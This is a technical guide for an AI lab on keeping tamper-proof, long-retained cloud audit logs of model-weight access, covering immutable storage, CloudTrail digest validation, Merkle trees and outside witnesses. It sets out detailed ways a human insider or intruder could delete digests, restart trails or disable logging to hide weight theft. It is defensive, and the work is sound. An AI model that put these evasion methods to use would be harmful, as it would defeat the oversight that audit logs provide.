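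In November 2025, AWS added general deletion protection for CloudWatch log groups, which *Amazon CloudWatch now supports deletion protection for logs* (2025) describes as a guard against unintended deletion. The protection is off by default, according to AWS's *Protecting log groups from deletion*, and once it is on, one command disables it. It would stop a careless engineer, but not an intruder with permission to disable it and delete the log group.

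The direct route is also poorly suited to archiving because CloudTrail first delivers events to log groups in each member account, and a centralization rule then copies them to a central account. An intruder who administers the training account could therefore reach a copy of the logs. An organization trail delivers log files straight to the archive bucket, so the member account never holds them.

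A new lab should therefore keep its archive in S3 and use CloudWatch for searching, so that losing a log group would only be an inconvenience. The lab needs the S3 archive for network activity events in any case, because CloudWatch's direct route doesn't carry them. A lab that already uses Lake can move its history to CloudWatch, except for events from before 2023, which it can leave in Lake or export to a bucket in the archive account.

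## Locking stored logs against deletion

An administrator of the log archive account can delete any unlocked log file. AWS, Google Cloud and Azure all offer immutable storage, in which nobody can change or delete a file until a set date. The lab has to choose that date and guard against several ways of losing logs that a lock doesn't prevent.

### How S3 locks a file

S3 can lock stored logs with Object Lock, which works only in buckets that keep old versions of files. Uploading a file to such a bucket under an existing name adds a new version and leaves the old one in place. Each lock covers a single version, according to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*. A version can have a retention period, which protects it until a set date, a legal hold, which lasts until somebody with the `s3:PutObjectLegalHold` permission removes it, or both.

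If the lab sets a default retention period on the archive bucket, S3 calculates when the lock on each new log file will expire and stores that date with the file. An intruder who later cuts the default from two years to one day weakens only the logs that arrive afterwards. The default doesn't cover files already in the bucket when it was set, but AWS's *Object Lock* describes a batch tool that can lock billions of them at once.

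A program that uploads a file can override the default retention period. An intruder who controls the program that copies host logs might lock them for only one day, the minimum. The intruder could also fill the bucket with junk files and lock them for centuries at the lab's expense, because AWS sets no maximum. The lab can prevent both by setting minimum and maximum retention periods in the bucket policy.

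### One deletion attempt in two modes

Every retention period uses either governance mode or compliance mode. Suppose an archive administrator has helped someone copy a model's weights and wants to delete the log file that records the copying.

The administrator first deletes the file without specifying a version. In both modes, the request succeeds and the file disappears from the normal listing. But S3 has only added a delete marker, and the locked version is still there. An investigator who lists only current files would miss it, so they should list all versions. In a bucket where nobody has reason to delete anything, a delete marker is also a sign of tampering.

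Next, the administrator asks S3 to delete that specific version. In governance mode, S3 permanently deletes the log only if the administrator has the `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` permission and the request includes a header to bypass the lock. Otherwise, S3 returns an "access denied" error. The S3 web console adds this header automatically, so an administrator with the permission could delete a locked log by mistake.

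In S3's compliance mode, no one can delete a locked log file before its retention period ends, not even the root user, who has full control of the account. The administrator also can't shorten the retention period or switch the file to governance mode. Uploading an empty file under the same name adds a new version and leaves the original in place. According to AWS, the only way to delete the file early is to delete the AWS account.

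Governance mode is useful for a trial because the lab can still correct a mistake. It is too weak for the archive, since an administrator who can change permissions may be able to grant themselves the right to bypass the lock. The lab should switch to compliance mode once it has tested its settings.

AWS also recommends MFA delete, a setting that requires a second sign-in factor before anyone can delete a version. This would stop a thief who has only a password, but not an administrator who also has the second-factor device. MFA delete can't be combined with lifecycle rules, which move old logs to cheaper storage or delete them automatically, so a lab that already uses compliance mode has little reason to turn it on.

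### Locks on Google Cloud and Azure

A lab on Google Cloud can keep its archive in log buckets, which belong to the logging service, or in ordinary Cloud Storage buckets.

If somebody deletes an unlocked log bucket, the deletion stays pending for seven days, according to Google Cloud's *Configure log buckets*. During that time, the bucket keeps receiving new logs and the lab can restore it. Shortening the retention period also starts a seven-day grace period, during which expired entries are hidden but the lab can recover them by lengthening the retention period again.

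Once the lab locks a log bucket, nobody can delete it or change its retention period. To get rid of it, the lab has to wait for every entry to expire and then contact Google support. The web console doesn't offer the lock, so the lab has to use the command line or the API. The lab should turn on SQL searching before locking the bucket, because Google Cloud doesn't allow that upgrade afterward.

Cloud Storage has a separate feature, described in Google Cloud's *Bucket Lock*, that applies one retention period to every file in the bucket, including files already there. Locking the period is irreversible, although the lab can still lengthen it.

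Azure starts each retention policy in an unlocked state for testing. An unlocked policy prevents people from deleting files, but an administrator can shorten or remove the policy. Microsoft's *Immutable storage overview* recommends locking it, typically within 24 hours. Once the policy is locked, nobody can shorten or remove it. If it covers a whole container, Azure's equivalent of a bucket, the lab can extend it only five times.

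Some programs create a file and then keep adding to it, which an Azure policy blocks unless the lab allows protected appends. The lab should therefore test log delivery before locking the policy, and should use a short retention period for its tests. In *WORM blob storage on Azure*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, a user asked how to remove three small test files they had locked for 146,000 days, or 400 years. A Microsoft employee replied that Azure does not let customers delete a container or storage account that holds files under a locked policy.

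| | AWS, compliance mode | Google Cloud log bucket | Google Cloud Storage bucket | Azure container |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the lab lengthen the period after locking? | Yes | Apparently not, since the lock blocks updates | Yes | Yes, five times |
| Longest period | No limit | 3,650 days | 100 years | 400 years |
| Can somebody delete the account or project that contains the logs? | Yes | Yes, unless the lab adds a lien, a setting that blocks deletion | Only after removing the lien that Google Cloud adds automatically | Azure refuses to delete the storage account |

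### Logs that never arrive

Even in compliance mode, a lock does not protect logs that never reach the bucket. An archive administrator could, for example, change the bucket policy to stop CloudTrail from writing to it.

The lab needs an alert that fires when logging stops unexpectedly. *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021) required US agencies to send such an alert in near real time and to investigate promptly. The lab's alert should go to somebody who doesn't administer the archive.

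### Destroying the encryption key

Object Lock protects an encrypted log file but not the key that decrypts it. When somebody schedules a key for deletion, AWS immediately stops all use of the key, according to AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion*. Logs encrypted with it become unreadable, and CloudTrail can't use it to encrypt new ones. The lab has 30 days by default to cancel the deletion, but an intruder would presumably choose the minimum of 7. If the lab doesn't cancel in time, the locked logs become permanently unreadable.

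Customers who import their own key material into AWS can import it again if somebody deletes only the material. A backup of the material may not help if somebody deletes a symmetric key itself, because AWS warns that no new key can then decrypt the old data. The exception is a key with a replica in another Region.

The lab can use a service control policy to block key deletion in the account that holds the key, and raise an alarm if anyone tries it. Alternatively, it can encrypt a second copy of the logs with keys that AWS manages, since AWS's *Schedule key deletion* says customers can't schedule those for deletion. But anyone with permission to read the files can then read the logs without separate permission to use a key.

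Google Cloud handles this case better because it doesn't let customers destroy a key version that encrypts unexpired files in a locked Cloud Storage bucket.

### Closing the account

On AWS, somebody who can close the log archive account can get around compliance mode. A service control policy can stop the archive's own administrators from closing the account, but it doesn't restrict the management account. The lab should ask AWS how long files survive after an account is closed and whether the lab could reopen the account before they are deleted.

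On Google Cloud, locking a Cloud Storage bucket adds a lien that stops anyone from deleting the project. The lab has to add the lien itself for a locked Cloud Logging bucket. Anyone with the owner role can remove a lien, so in both cases the lab should limit who has permission to change liens.

Azure blocks deletion of a storage account that contains a locked policy, but Microsoft's *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data* warns that an unlocked policy doesn't give this protection. Even a locked policy doesn't guarantee storage if the lab stops paying, because Microsoft then applies the data retention terms in the lab's contract.

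### Search copies and the second archive

A lock on the archive doesn't protect the copy that analysts search, so an intruder may still be able to delete or edit it. The lab should practise rebuilding that copy from the archive to learn how long it takes.

A second archive protects against key destruction and account closure, provided different people control it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident response company Mandiant, describes ransomware groups that deleted backups from cloud storage before demanding payment. It recommends keeping backups in immutable storage, separate from a company's main sign-in system.

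The separate sign-in system matters because intruders often target the main one. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes espionage in which intruders copied virtual machines that ran single sign-on systems and password vaults. An intruder with that data might be able to sign in as any administrator, so two archives with different administrators would offer little protection if both relied on the same sign-in system.

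The example lab could open a second AWS account outside its organization, with separate administrators, logins, encryption key and compliance lock. A program in that account would fetch new files from the first archive, as with the CoreWeave logs, so the first archive would hold no credentials for the second. Keeping the second copy with another provider would also protect against AWS closing all the lab's accounts, but would take more work to set up.

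### How long intruders go unnoticed

The retention period should be longer than the time an intruder is likely to go unnoticed, which security companies call dwell time. Kutscher gives a global median of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. The median was 122 days for espionage, and also 122 days for North Korean IT workers who had got jobs at the victim companies.

Intruders in the BRICKSTORM campaign went undetected for much longer, an average of 393 days, according to Yoder and colleagues, writing for Google. The intruders used malware, also called BRICKSTORM, that gave them hidden access to network equipment and other devices that often can't run security software. Yoder and colleagues link the campaign to groups they suspect of working for China. In many cases the victims' logs from the time of entry had already expired, so Mandiant couldn't tell how the intruders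 had got in.

| Retention period | Median intrusion, 14 days | Median espionage case, 122 days | Average BRICKSTORM case, 393 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, the default for Google Cloud log buckets | Covered | 92 days short | 363 days short |
| 90 days, AWS's event history | Covered | 32 days short | 303 days short |
| 1 year, the US federal minimum since May 2026 | Covered | Covered | 28 days short |
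| 30 months, the earlier federal rule | Covered | Covered | Covered, with about 520 days to spare |

These figures probably understate the problem because they include only intrusions that were discovered, and some BRICKSTORM victims must have taken longer than the average to discover theirs. An intruder who knows the retention period can also wait for it to pass. Mandiant recovered one copy of BRICKSTORM with a timer that kept it from contacting its operators until a date months away.

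### Why the US government shortened its rule

Young's 2021 memorandum, M-21-31, followed the SolarWinds intrusion into federal agencies. According to AWS, it required agencies on AWS to keep certain logs for 30 months, with 12 months in storage they could search instantly and another 18 in slower storage.

The White House budget office cancelled that rule on 22 May 2026. Vought (2026), in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, wrote that keeping vast amounts of data "without clear utility" had been neither practical nor cost-effective for most agencies. Under the new rule, agencies must keep their logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for a year. The memorandum's scale for grading agencies is less strict, since an agency needs only three months of searchable logs to reach "advanced", the highest level with a deadline. Vought also told CISA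 to recommend when agencies should keep logs for longer.

Storage cost may not have been the agencies' main difficulty. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office found that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the deadline for the top level of the old rule (Federal News Network, *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements*, 2026). The agencies said that lack of staff, technical problems with logging and limits on sharing threat information had made it harder to prepare for incidents.

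The old rule covered many kinds of systems across the government, whereas a lab can keep a few important logs for a long time and delete the rest sooner. The new minimum is too short for logs of access to model weights. A lab that kept those logs only for the minimum period would have lost the first four weeks of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion, when the intruders got in.

### Choosing a period for the lab

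The retention period doesn't have to include time for an investigation, because the lab can extend the locks as soon as it suspects an intrusion. On AWS it should extend the compliance-mode retention period rather than rely on a legal hold, which anyone with the right permission can remove. A hold is more useful when a court case or investigation has no clear end date. The lab can use the batch tool to extend the locks on all existing logs. It should also export AWS's event history, which AWS keeps for 90 days, because the lab can't extend that period.

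Detection could still take a long time. Storm-0558 may have had its stolen key for two years before anyone noticed. Adding six months gives 30 months, the same as the old federal rule, which would be a reasonable minimum for logs of sign-ins, permission changes, key use and reads of the weights. Network and host logs can be much larger, so the lab might keep most of them for a year, but it should keep the full 30 months of logs from machines that handle weights.

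Some models may be worth stealing for longer than that. For those, the lab can adapt the Cyber Safety Review Board's retention rule for signing keys, which is the period of use plus at least two years. The lab can do this with an AWS setting called variable retention. It gives each log file an "event hold" with a duration of two years, then releases the hold when it decides the model is no longer worth stealing. S3 keeps the file locked for two years after the release. If an intruder released the hold early, the lab would still have two years to notice.

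### Storage cost

Keeping logs longer would cost the example lab relatively little. Thirty months of its weight-read logs would take up 44 to 87 TB after compression. Storing them in S3 would cost about $1,000 to $2,000 a month, compared with $400 to $800 for one year of logs. A second archive at the same price would double the cost. Even then, storage would cost much less than the $14,305 a month that the lab pays AWS to generate the events.

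A mistake in compliance mode is more expensive because the lab can't delete the data early. If somebody accidentally sent the read logs for all the training data to the archive, the lab would have to pay to store them for 30 months. Giving each type of log its own bucket and retention period would limit the cost.

### Privacy and sensitive logs

Audit logs contain personal data, such as names, network addresses and the times when people worked. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organizations from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. A lab can argue that it needs 30 months to detect espionage, but it should write down its reasons and get legal advice before locking anything. In compliance mode, it couldn't delete an employee's records early even if a court ordered it to.

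To reduce the personal data in locked logs, the lab could use a staff number such as `e4172` as the session name and keep the list matching numbers to names elsewhere. It could then delete a person's name from the list without changing the logs. But an intruder could delete the name too, so the list needs a protected backup until the logs expire. The lab could instead encrypt each month's logs with a separate key and destroy the key to erase them, but anyone who controlled the keys could then destroy evidence.

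Logs can also help an intruder by showing which roles can read the weights, where the checkpoints are, and which accounts are rarely used. Records of shell sessions are riskier because they may include typed passwords. In one BRICKSTORM case, the intruders used credentials from a script they had viewed earlier.

A lock that stops people from tampering with logs also stops them from deleting secrets recorded there. If a researcher types a password into a recorded session, the lab can't remove it from the archive and has to change the password. The lab should therefore filter out known secrets before the logs reach the archive, and keep shell recordings in a separate bucket with its own key. Vought's highest level of log management requires agencies to grant access to logs only when somebody needs it, and to get two approvals before disposing of old logs.

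## Proving that logs are complete and unaltered

Investigators can use cryptographic checks to determine whether a file in the archive came from CloudTrail and whether someone has altered an unlocked copy, provided the lab knows which kinds of tampering the checks miss. Locking the archive isn't enough to establish either.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash. CloudTrail uses a hash function called SHA-256, which always produces 32 bytes. Changing a single character in the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. An investigator who has the original hash of a log file can therefore tell whether the file has changed.

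An intruder who can edit the log file may also be able to edit the stored hash, so the hash needs a digital signature. The signer computes the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. AWS keeps the private keys for CloudTrail, so even an administrator of the lab's management account can't sign a false hash.

### How CloudTrail signs its logs

CloudTrail computes a hash of every log file it delivers. Once an hour, it delivers a digest file that lists that hour's log files and their hashes. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* explains that the digests go to the same bucket as the logs, in a separate folder. Each account and Region has its own series of digests.

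A digest also contains the location, hash and signature of the previous digest, according to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*. If an account has no activity for an hour, CloudTrail still delivers a digest with an empty list, so an investigator can tell an inactive hour from one whose digest is missing.

CloudTrail doesn't sign the digest file directly. It builds a string of four lines and signs that, as AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* explains:

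```
end time of the digest, such as 2026-10-05T14:00:00Z
bucket name/path of the digest file
SHA-256 hash of the digest file, in hexadecimal
signature of the previous digest, in hexadecimal
```

Newline characters separate the lines of the string. CloudTrail hashes the string with SHA-256 and signs the result with the RSA algorithm. It stores the signature in the digest's S3 metadata, because a file can't contain a signature that depends on its own hash. The first digest in a series has no predecessor, so the last line of its string is the word `null`, according to *validation.py* from an older release of Amazon's checking tool.

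Each digest includes a copy of the previous digest's signature, which links the digests in a hash chain. If somebody stole AWS's private key and re-signed an altered digest, the new signature would not match the copy in the next digest. The thief would have to update and re-sign every later digest as well.

### Tampering with three hourly digests

Suppose CloudTrail delivers digests at 13:00, 14:00 and 15:00, and each lists 12 log files. An insider copies the newest checkpoint at 13:20, so the 14:00 digest lists the log file that records the copying. At 15:10 an investigator checks the period from noon to 15:00 with the AWS command-line tool's `validate-logs` command.

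The command starts with the newest digest. It checks that the digest is in the location recorded inside it, verifies the signature, and hashes each log file the digest lists. Then it does the same for the previous digest. The table shows what the command would report for different kinds of tampering by the insider.

| What the insider did | Error | Valid digests | Valid log files |
|---|---|---|---|
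| Nothing | None | 3 of 3 | 36 of 36 |
| Edited the log file | `hash value doesn't match` | 3 of 3 | 35 of 36 |
| Edited the log file and its hash in the 14:00 digest | `signature verification failed` | 2 of 3 | 24 of 24 |
| Deleted the 14:00 digest | `not found` | 2 of 3 | 24 of 24 |
| Deleted the 14:00 and 15:00 digests | None | 1 of 1 | 12 of 12 |

If a digest fails, the command doesn't check the log files listed in that digest and leaves them out of the count. In a sample output from AWS, all 63 log files counted are valid, even though one of the 23 digests is not. An investigator who looked only at the log file count would miss an hour of unchecked logs.

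The 15:00 digest contains the location of the 14:00 digest, so the command can detect that the 14:00 digest is missing. It reports the error and continues with the 13:00 digest. The log files from the missing hour may still be in the bucket, but the command can't validate them.

Deleting the newest digests causes no error because no later digest refers to them. The only sign is in the summary, which shows that the investigator requested results up to 15:00 but the command found them only up to 13:00. In Amazon's code, the command also exits with a success status, so a script that checks only that status would raise no alarm, even if somebody had deleted every digest.

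Validation results normally end slightly before the requested end time, which makes a suspicious gap there easier to overlook. In an example in AWS's *validate-logs*, all three digests are valid, but the results end about 51 minutes early. Since digests arrive hourly, a lab could raise an alert if the gap exceeds two hours.

If the trail keeps running, the 16:00 digest will contain the location of the deleted 15:00 digest, so a check after 16:00 would report the 15:00 digest as missing. To hide the deletion, the insider would have to keep deleting new digests or stop the trail.

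Stopping and restarting the trail can also hide deleted digests. CloudTrail delivers a final digest when logging stops and begins a new series when logging restarts. The first digest of the new series contains no reference to the old one. If the insider stops the trail, deletes every digest after 13:00, and restarts the trail at 17:00, Amazon's code would falsely report that CloudTrail delivered no log files between 13:00 and 17:00, and it wouldn't count the gap as an error.

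AWS describes modifying, deleting or forging log files without detection as "computationally infeasible". That seems fair for edits to a log file, but too strong if someone can delete the newest digests or restart the trail. Locked storage doesn't change the validation command's output, but if the results end earlier than expected, an investigator can look for delete markers and recover the digests.

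### Turning validation on and using it

According to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*, validation is on by default for trails that a customer creates in the web console. Customers who use the `create-trail` command or the API have to request it, which in the API means setting `EnableLogFileValidation` to true. The first digests arrive about an hour after the customer turns validation on.

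If somebody turns validation off for a week, CloudTrail never creates digests for that week's log files. Turning validation back on starts a new series of digests. The lab should therefore treat a change to this setting as seriously as an attempt to stop the trail.

Turning on validation only makes CloudTrail deliver digests, which someone still has to check. Each run of the validation command covers one Region and, for an organization trail, one account. A lab with five accounts in ten Regions would need 50 runs for a full check, so it should schedule them.

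The command downloads every log file each time it runs. The example lab stores 48 to 95 GB of weight-read logs a day, which would take 6 to 13 minutes to download at one gigabit per second. Thirty months of logs would take four to eight days. Checking each day's logs the next day and keeping the results would spare an investigator that wait during an emergency.

Errors can have causes other than tampering. If a mistake in the bucket policy stops delivery, CloudTrail resends the missing digests after somebody fixes the policy. They may arrive out of order, so the chain can look broken for a while. The lab can check for a delivery failure by running `get-trail-status` and looking for an error under `LatestDigestDeliveryError`.

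CloudTrail also delivers backfill digests for log files that it left out of the original digest because of processing delays. These form a separate chain, which the current version of the command checks after the main chain. A lab that wrote its own checking tool may have to add this check.

The `aws cloudtrail validate-logs` command checks only log files that a digest lists, so a forged log file that an intruder adds to the bucket won't cause validation to fail. An investigator can find the forgery by running the command with `--verbose`, which prints the name of every file it checks. A file in the bucket that isn't in the output didn't come from CloudTrail, unless its digest is missing or invalid.

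### Checking a copy somewhere else

AWS's command works only on files in their original location. To check the second archive, the lab needs its own tool and has to save two things that are easy to forget.

The signature of the newest digest exists only in the S3 metadata until the next digest arrives with a copy of it, so a program that copies just the digest file loses the signature. The lab also has to download the public keys from AWS for each Region. The keys in AWS's examples are each valid for 30 days, so a 30-month archive might need about 30 per Region.

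A custom tool can also be stricter than the older release of the command, which checks each digest against the signature in that digest's own metadata and uses the next digest only to find the file. A tool that follows AWS's instructions takes the signature from the next digest instead, so it would catch a replacement digest that had its own valid signature but didn't match the rest of the chain.

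CloudTrail's digests cover only CloudTrail's own log files. Host logs, Lustre changelogs and flow logs need another form of protection.

### Keys that change after every entry

If a training machine signs its own log entries, an intruder with root could steal the key and sign false ones. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), Schneier and Kelsey proposed changing the key after every entry and erasing the old one. This makes the log forward-secure, which means that an intruder who steals the current key can't use it to forge earlier entries.

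The machine begins with a secret, *A*₀, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry *j*, it then does the following:

1. It derives an encryption key from the current secret *A*ⱼ and encrypts the entry.
2. It extends a hash chain by hashing the previous chain value, the encrypted entry and the entry's type. The result is *Y*ⱼ.
3. It uses *A*ⱼ to compute a message authentication code for *Y*ⱼ. This is a short tag that nobody can produce without the secret.
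4. It replaces the secret with a hash of itself, *A*ⱼ₊₁ = hash("Increment Hash", *A*ⱼ), and erases *A*ⱼ and the encryption key.

Since nobody can run a hash function backwards, the new secret doesn't reveal the old one. The trusted machine still has *A*₀, so it can compute any later secret and check every entry.

Suppose entry 58 records the program that an intruder used to gain root, and the intruder takes control after entry 60. The machine's memory now contains *A*₆₁. The intruder can't forge a harmless replacement for entry 58 because its tag requires *A*₅₈, which no longer exists on the machine. Replacing entry 58 would also change the chain values of entries 59 and 60, and the intruder can't recompute their tags either. The intruder can delete all three entries, but the trusted machine will detect that they are missing.

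The intruder also can't read the earlier entries. That would help a lab whose host logs may contain passwords.

Schneier and Kelsey also partly solved the problem of the missing end. When the machine closes a log properly, it writes a final entry using the current secret, then erases the secret. An intruder who cuts the log off after entry 57 can't add a valid closing entry there, because that would also require *A*₅₈. A log without a closing entry is therefore suspicious, although a crash would presumably leave the log without one too.

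The method does not protect entries written after the break-in. Schneier and Kelsey point out that an intruder can take over the machine and continue the log with false entries, or fake a break-in hours after the real one. Kelsey repeated the warning in an email quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), saying that such logs work only if the machine can be trusted when it writes them.

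The trusted machine is another weak point, because anyone who steals *A*₀ from it can forge the entire log. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter add that outsiders can't verify logs that rely on shared secrets. Public-key schemes avoid this problem, but the three researchers say these schemes require a lot of computation.

Schneier and Kelsey wrote that a machine with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine should simply send it each log entry immediately. A training cluster usually has such a connection, so changing keys would protect only the entries not yet sent. It would also slow the machine down, as KennyLoggings does.

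### One tree over a billion events

A hash chain is inefficient for checking one event without the whole log, because the verifier needs a hash for every event between that one and the newest value in the chain.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) uses a Merkle tree, a structure that combines hashes in pairs, to make changes to a log detectable. For a log of eight events, the log keeper hashes each event, then hashes neighbouring pairs to get four hashes, then two, and finally one, called the root. Changing any event changes its hash and every hash computed from it, including the root.

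Suppose an auditor has the root and wants to check whether event 3 is in the log. The log keeper sends the event and three hashes: the hash of event 4, the combined hash of events 1 and 2, and the combined hash of events 5 to 8. The auditor hashes event 3, combines the result with the three hashes in order, and compares the final hash with the root. If they match, event 3 is in the log at that position.

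Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A full tree with 30 levels of pairs holds 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) events, and a proof for one of them needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. With a hash chain of a billion events, a proof for a randomly chosen event would need 500 million hashes on average, or 16 GB.

Real proofs can be somewhat larger because a growing log usually has a partly filled tree. Crosby and Wallach give an upper limit of twice the number of levels, which would be 1,920 bytes here. In a test with 80 million events, their prototype returned a proof of about 3 KB, compared with 800 MB for a hash chain.

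Crosby and Wallach call their version a history tree because it can also prove that a newer log extends an older one. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had three events, and it now has seven. The log keeper sends five hashes: the combined hash of events 1 and 2, the separate hashes of events 3 and 4, the combined hash of events 5 and 6, and the hash of event 7. The auditor recomputes the old root from the hashes that cover events 1 to 3 and computes the new root from all five. If the results match the saved root and the log's current root, nobody has changed the first three events.

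The tree also lets the log keeper prove that a search result is complete. Suppose the lab flags every read of the weights when it adds the event to the log. Each hash in the tree then covers an additional marker that shows whether any event below it is flagged. If an investigator asks for all flagged events, the log keeper can leave out whole branches and prove that they contain none, so an administrator who ran the search could not omit a read without being detected.

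The prototype handled 1,750 events per second on a single processor core, or 10,500 if other hardware computed the signatures. The example lab generates 477 million data events a day across two accounts, an average of about 5,500 per second. The lab could reduce the load by adding one hash per log file instead of one per event. It could also use Trillian, an existing program described in transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* that keeps logs in Merkle trees, instead of writing its own software.

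A lab that only checks its own CloudTrail logs gains little from a Merkle tree. CloudTrail produces one digest per hour, so 30 months come to about 21,900 digests for each account and Region, and a program can check them all. A tree is more useful for proving to an outsider, such as a regulator or another company, that a single event is in the log. The lab could reveal just that event and some hashes if the tree covered individual events, whereas CloudTrail's digests would require it to hand over the whole log file containing the event.

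### Stopping the log keeper from showing two histories

A signed root doesn't stop a dishonest log keeper from keeping two versions of the log. Suppose the administrator who runs the lab's log has helped someone copy a checkpoint. The administrator could show the security team a version that omits the checkpoint read, and show the weight storage team, which would notice the omission, a version that includes it. Both versions would have a valid signed root, and each would stay consistent with its own earlier entries as it grew.

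The two teams can expose this by comparing their signed roots. If the roots cover the same number of events but differ, the signatures prove that the administrator kept two histories. If one log is longer, the teams can ask for a proof that it extends the shorter one, which the administrator can't produce.

Crosby and Wallach suggest that a log's users forward every root they receive to several auditors. The log keeper can instead publish each root where everyone sees the same one. Their design depends on at least one auditor being honest and on the log keeper never knowing that a particular root will go unchecked.

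The lab should check every root, which takes little work because the proofs are so small. If auditors check only a random 10 percent of roots and an administrator tampers with 50, the chance that they miss all 50 is about 0.5 percent. But they would miss a single altered root 90 percent of the time, and one missing record may be all that a thief of model weights needs.

### What a valid signature leaves open

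A valid signature on a CloudTrail digest shows that the log files it lists have not changed since AWS delivered them. If an insider turned off data event logging before copying model weights and turned it on again afterwards, every digest from that period would still be valid. The digests would also be valid if CloudTrail failed to deliver an event.

A signature also can't show that the signer was honest. An intruder with control of AWS's logging systems could remove an event before CloudTrail hashed the file. Storm-0558's tokens had valid signatures too, which proved only that somebody had used Microsoft's key.

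AWS says a validated log file lets a customer state positively that particular credentials performed an action, but this doesn't prove that the person named in the log used them. If a thief used a researcher's stolen credentials, validation would prove only that the record of their use is genuine.

### What an outside witness adds

An outside witness is someone who regularly receives a short summary of the log, such as the root hash of a Merkle tree or the signature of the newest CloudTrail digest, and keeps it where the lab's administrators can't change it. The witness doesn't need to see the logs.

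In the example above, the witness would have received the signatures for the 14:00 and 15:00 digests soon after each digest was delivered. If the insider then deleted both digests, the investigator would know from the witness's records that they had existed. The insider could interfere with the program that sends the signatures, but the witness would notice that the signatures had stopped arriving.

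The lab can also send the witness the four lines that CloudTrail signs, so that the witness can verify each signature with AWS's public key as it arrives. The lines reveal an account number and the digest's location, but not who read what.

A witness also makes it possible to detect later tampering by AWS, or by a thief with AWS's key. They could re-sign an altered digest and every digest after it, and the new chain would pass every check, but its signatures would differ from the ones the witness already had. The witness can't detect the removal of an event if it happened before CloudTrail signed the original digest.

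The signatures take up little storage. With keys of the size in AWS's examples, each signature is 256 bytes, so 30 months of hourly signatures come to about 5.6 MB per account and Region.

The witness could be an accounting firm, another AI lab, or a public website. Schneier and Kelsey also describe machines that act as witnesses for one another, each recording the latest chain value of the other's log. To rewrite one machine's log undetected, an intruder would then have to alter the other's too. This offers less protection within a training cluster, because the same administrators often have root access to every machine.

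A witness can show that a log is missing but can't restore it, so the lab still needs a second copy. The lab and the witness should also agree in advance what happens when signatures stop arriving. For example, after two hours without a signature, the witness could phone a named person who has no administrator rights over the trail or the archive.

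## How intruders disable or avoid cloud logging, and how to notice

An intruder who can't change the log files in a locked archive may still be able to stop new ones from arriving. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruder techniques, lists this as T1685.002, under *Disable or Modify Tools* (April 2026). T1685.002 replaced an older entry, T1562.008, which the security company Glexia marks as revoked in its copy of the catalogue. Some published alarm rules still use the old number, so a lab looking for ready-made rules should search for both.

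Tampering with logs doesn't take much skill. According to MITRE's entry, Pacu, a free tool for testing AWS security, can disable both CloudTrail and flow logs.

### What each kind of tampering needs and leaves behind

AWS's *Impair Defenses* lists the API calls that can disable AWS logs. Festinger's *Blinding the Watchmen* (2026), a study for the security company Palo Alto Networks, compares AWS with Google Cloud.

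| Tampering | Permission it needs | Trace it leaves | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping or deleting a trail or sink | `StopLogging` or `DeleteTrail`; on Google Cloud, the right to update or delete sinks | A management event, then no new logs | An organization trail or aggregated sink; a policy that denies these calls |
| Narrowing what it records | `PutEventSelectors` or `UpdateTrail`; on Google Cloud, the right to change sinks or Data Access settings | A management event, while most logs keep arriving | The same |
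| Redirecting it | `UpdateTrail`; on Google Cloud, the right to update sinks | A management event that includes the new destination | The same |
| Making its encryption key unusable | `UpdateTrail`, or control of the key | A management event, then a delivery error | The same, with a separate key administrator |
| Altering stored files | The right to read and write files in the archive | A data event, if the lab logs data events for the archive | Locked storage; a bucket policy that lets only CloudTrail write |
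| Lowering a user's audit tier | The right to change licences or audit settings | A change to the user's settings, then no detailed records for that user | Few such administrators; regular checks of every user's settings |

In the example lab, an intruder would need the management account or a delegated administrator's account to tamper with the organization trail. The training account's own flow logs and CloudWatch log groups are easier targets. AWS's list includes the calls that delete a log group (`DeleteLogGroup`) or shorten its retention period (`PutRetentionPolicy`).

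Festinger rates a stopped trail as highly likely to be malicious but gives a deleted trail or sink a low rating, perhaps because companies routinely delete ones they no longer need. A lab with one organization trail has no routine reason to stop or delete it and should treat either event as an emergency.

Narrowing a trail is harder to notice than stopping it. An intruder could stop recording data events, limit the trail to one Region, or use AWS's caller-identity filter to exclude a single role. MITRE also lists turning off log file validation and removing the notification topic, through which AWS can announce new log files. The logs still arrive after either change, but the lab loses a way to notice other tampering.

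An intruder who redirects a trail to their own bucket cuts off the lab's logs and can watch the lab's activity, including its response to the intrusion. An intruder can also leave the existing trail alone and create a second one that delivers to their bucket. The lab's archive still receives everything, and checking for missing logs would not reveal the second trail, so the lab also needs an alert for new trails and sinks.

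If an intruder switches the trail to an encryption key that CloudTrail can't use, CloudTrail can't write the logs. Festinger found that AWS then shows a bucket access error even if the bucket is set up correctly, so an engineer could waste time fixing the wrong setting. On Google Cloud, undoing a change to a log bucket's key requires access to the intruder's key, so the lab may be unable to recover by itself.

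Altered log files can mislead analysts because search tools don't check signatures. In Festinger's demonstration, a search with Athena, AWS's query service, returned an edited CloudTrail record. Integrity validation would reveal the change and Object Lock would preserve the original, but a search may read only the newest version.

### How APT29 removed the record of mail theft

APT29 is a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence. In a 2022 account in the security news site Duo, Mandiant researcher Bienstock described how the group turned off the Purview Audit tier for selected accounts in a victim's Microsoft 365 system, then began targeting those accounts' inboxes.

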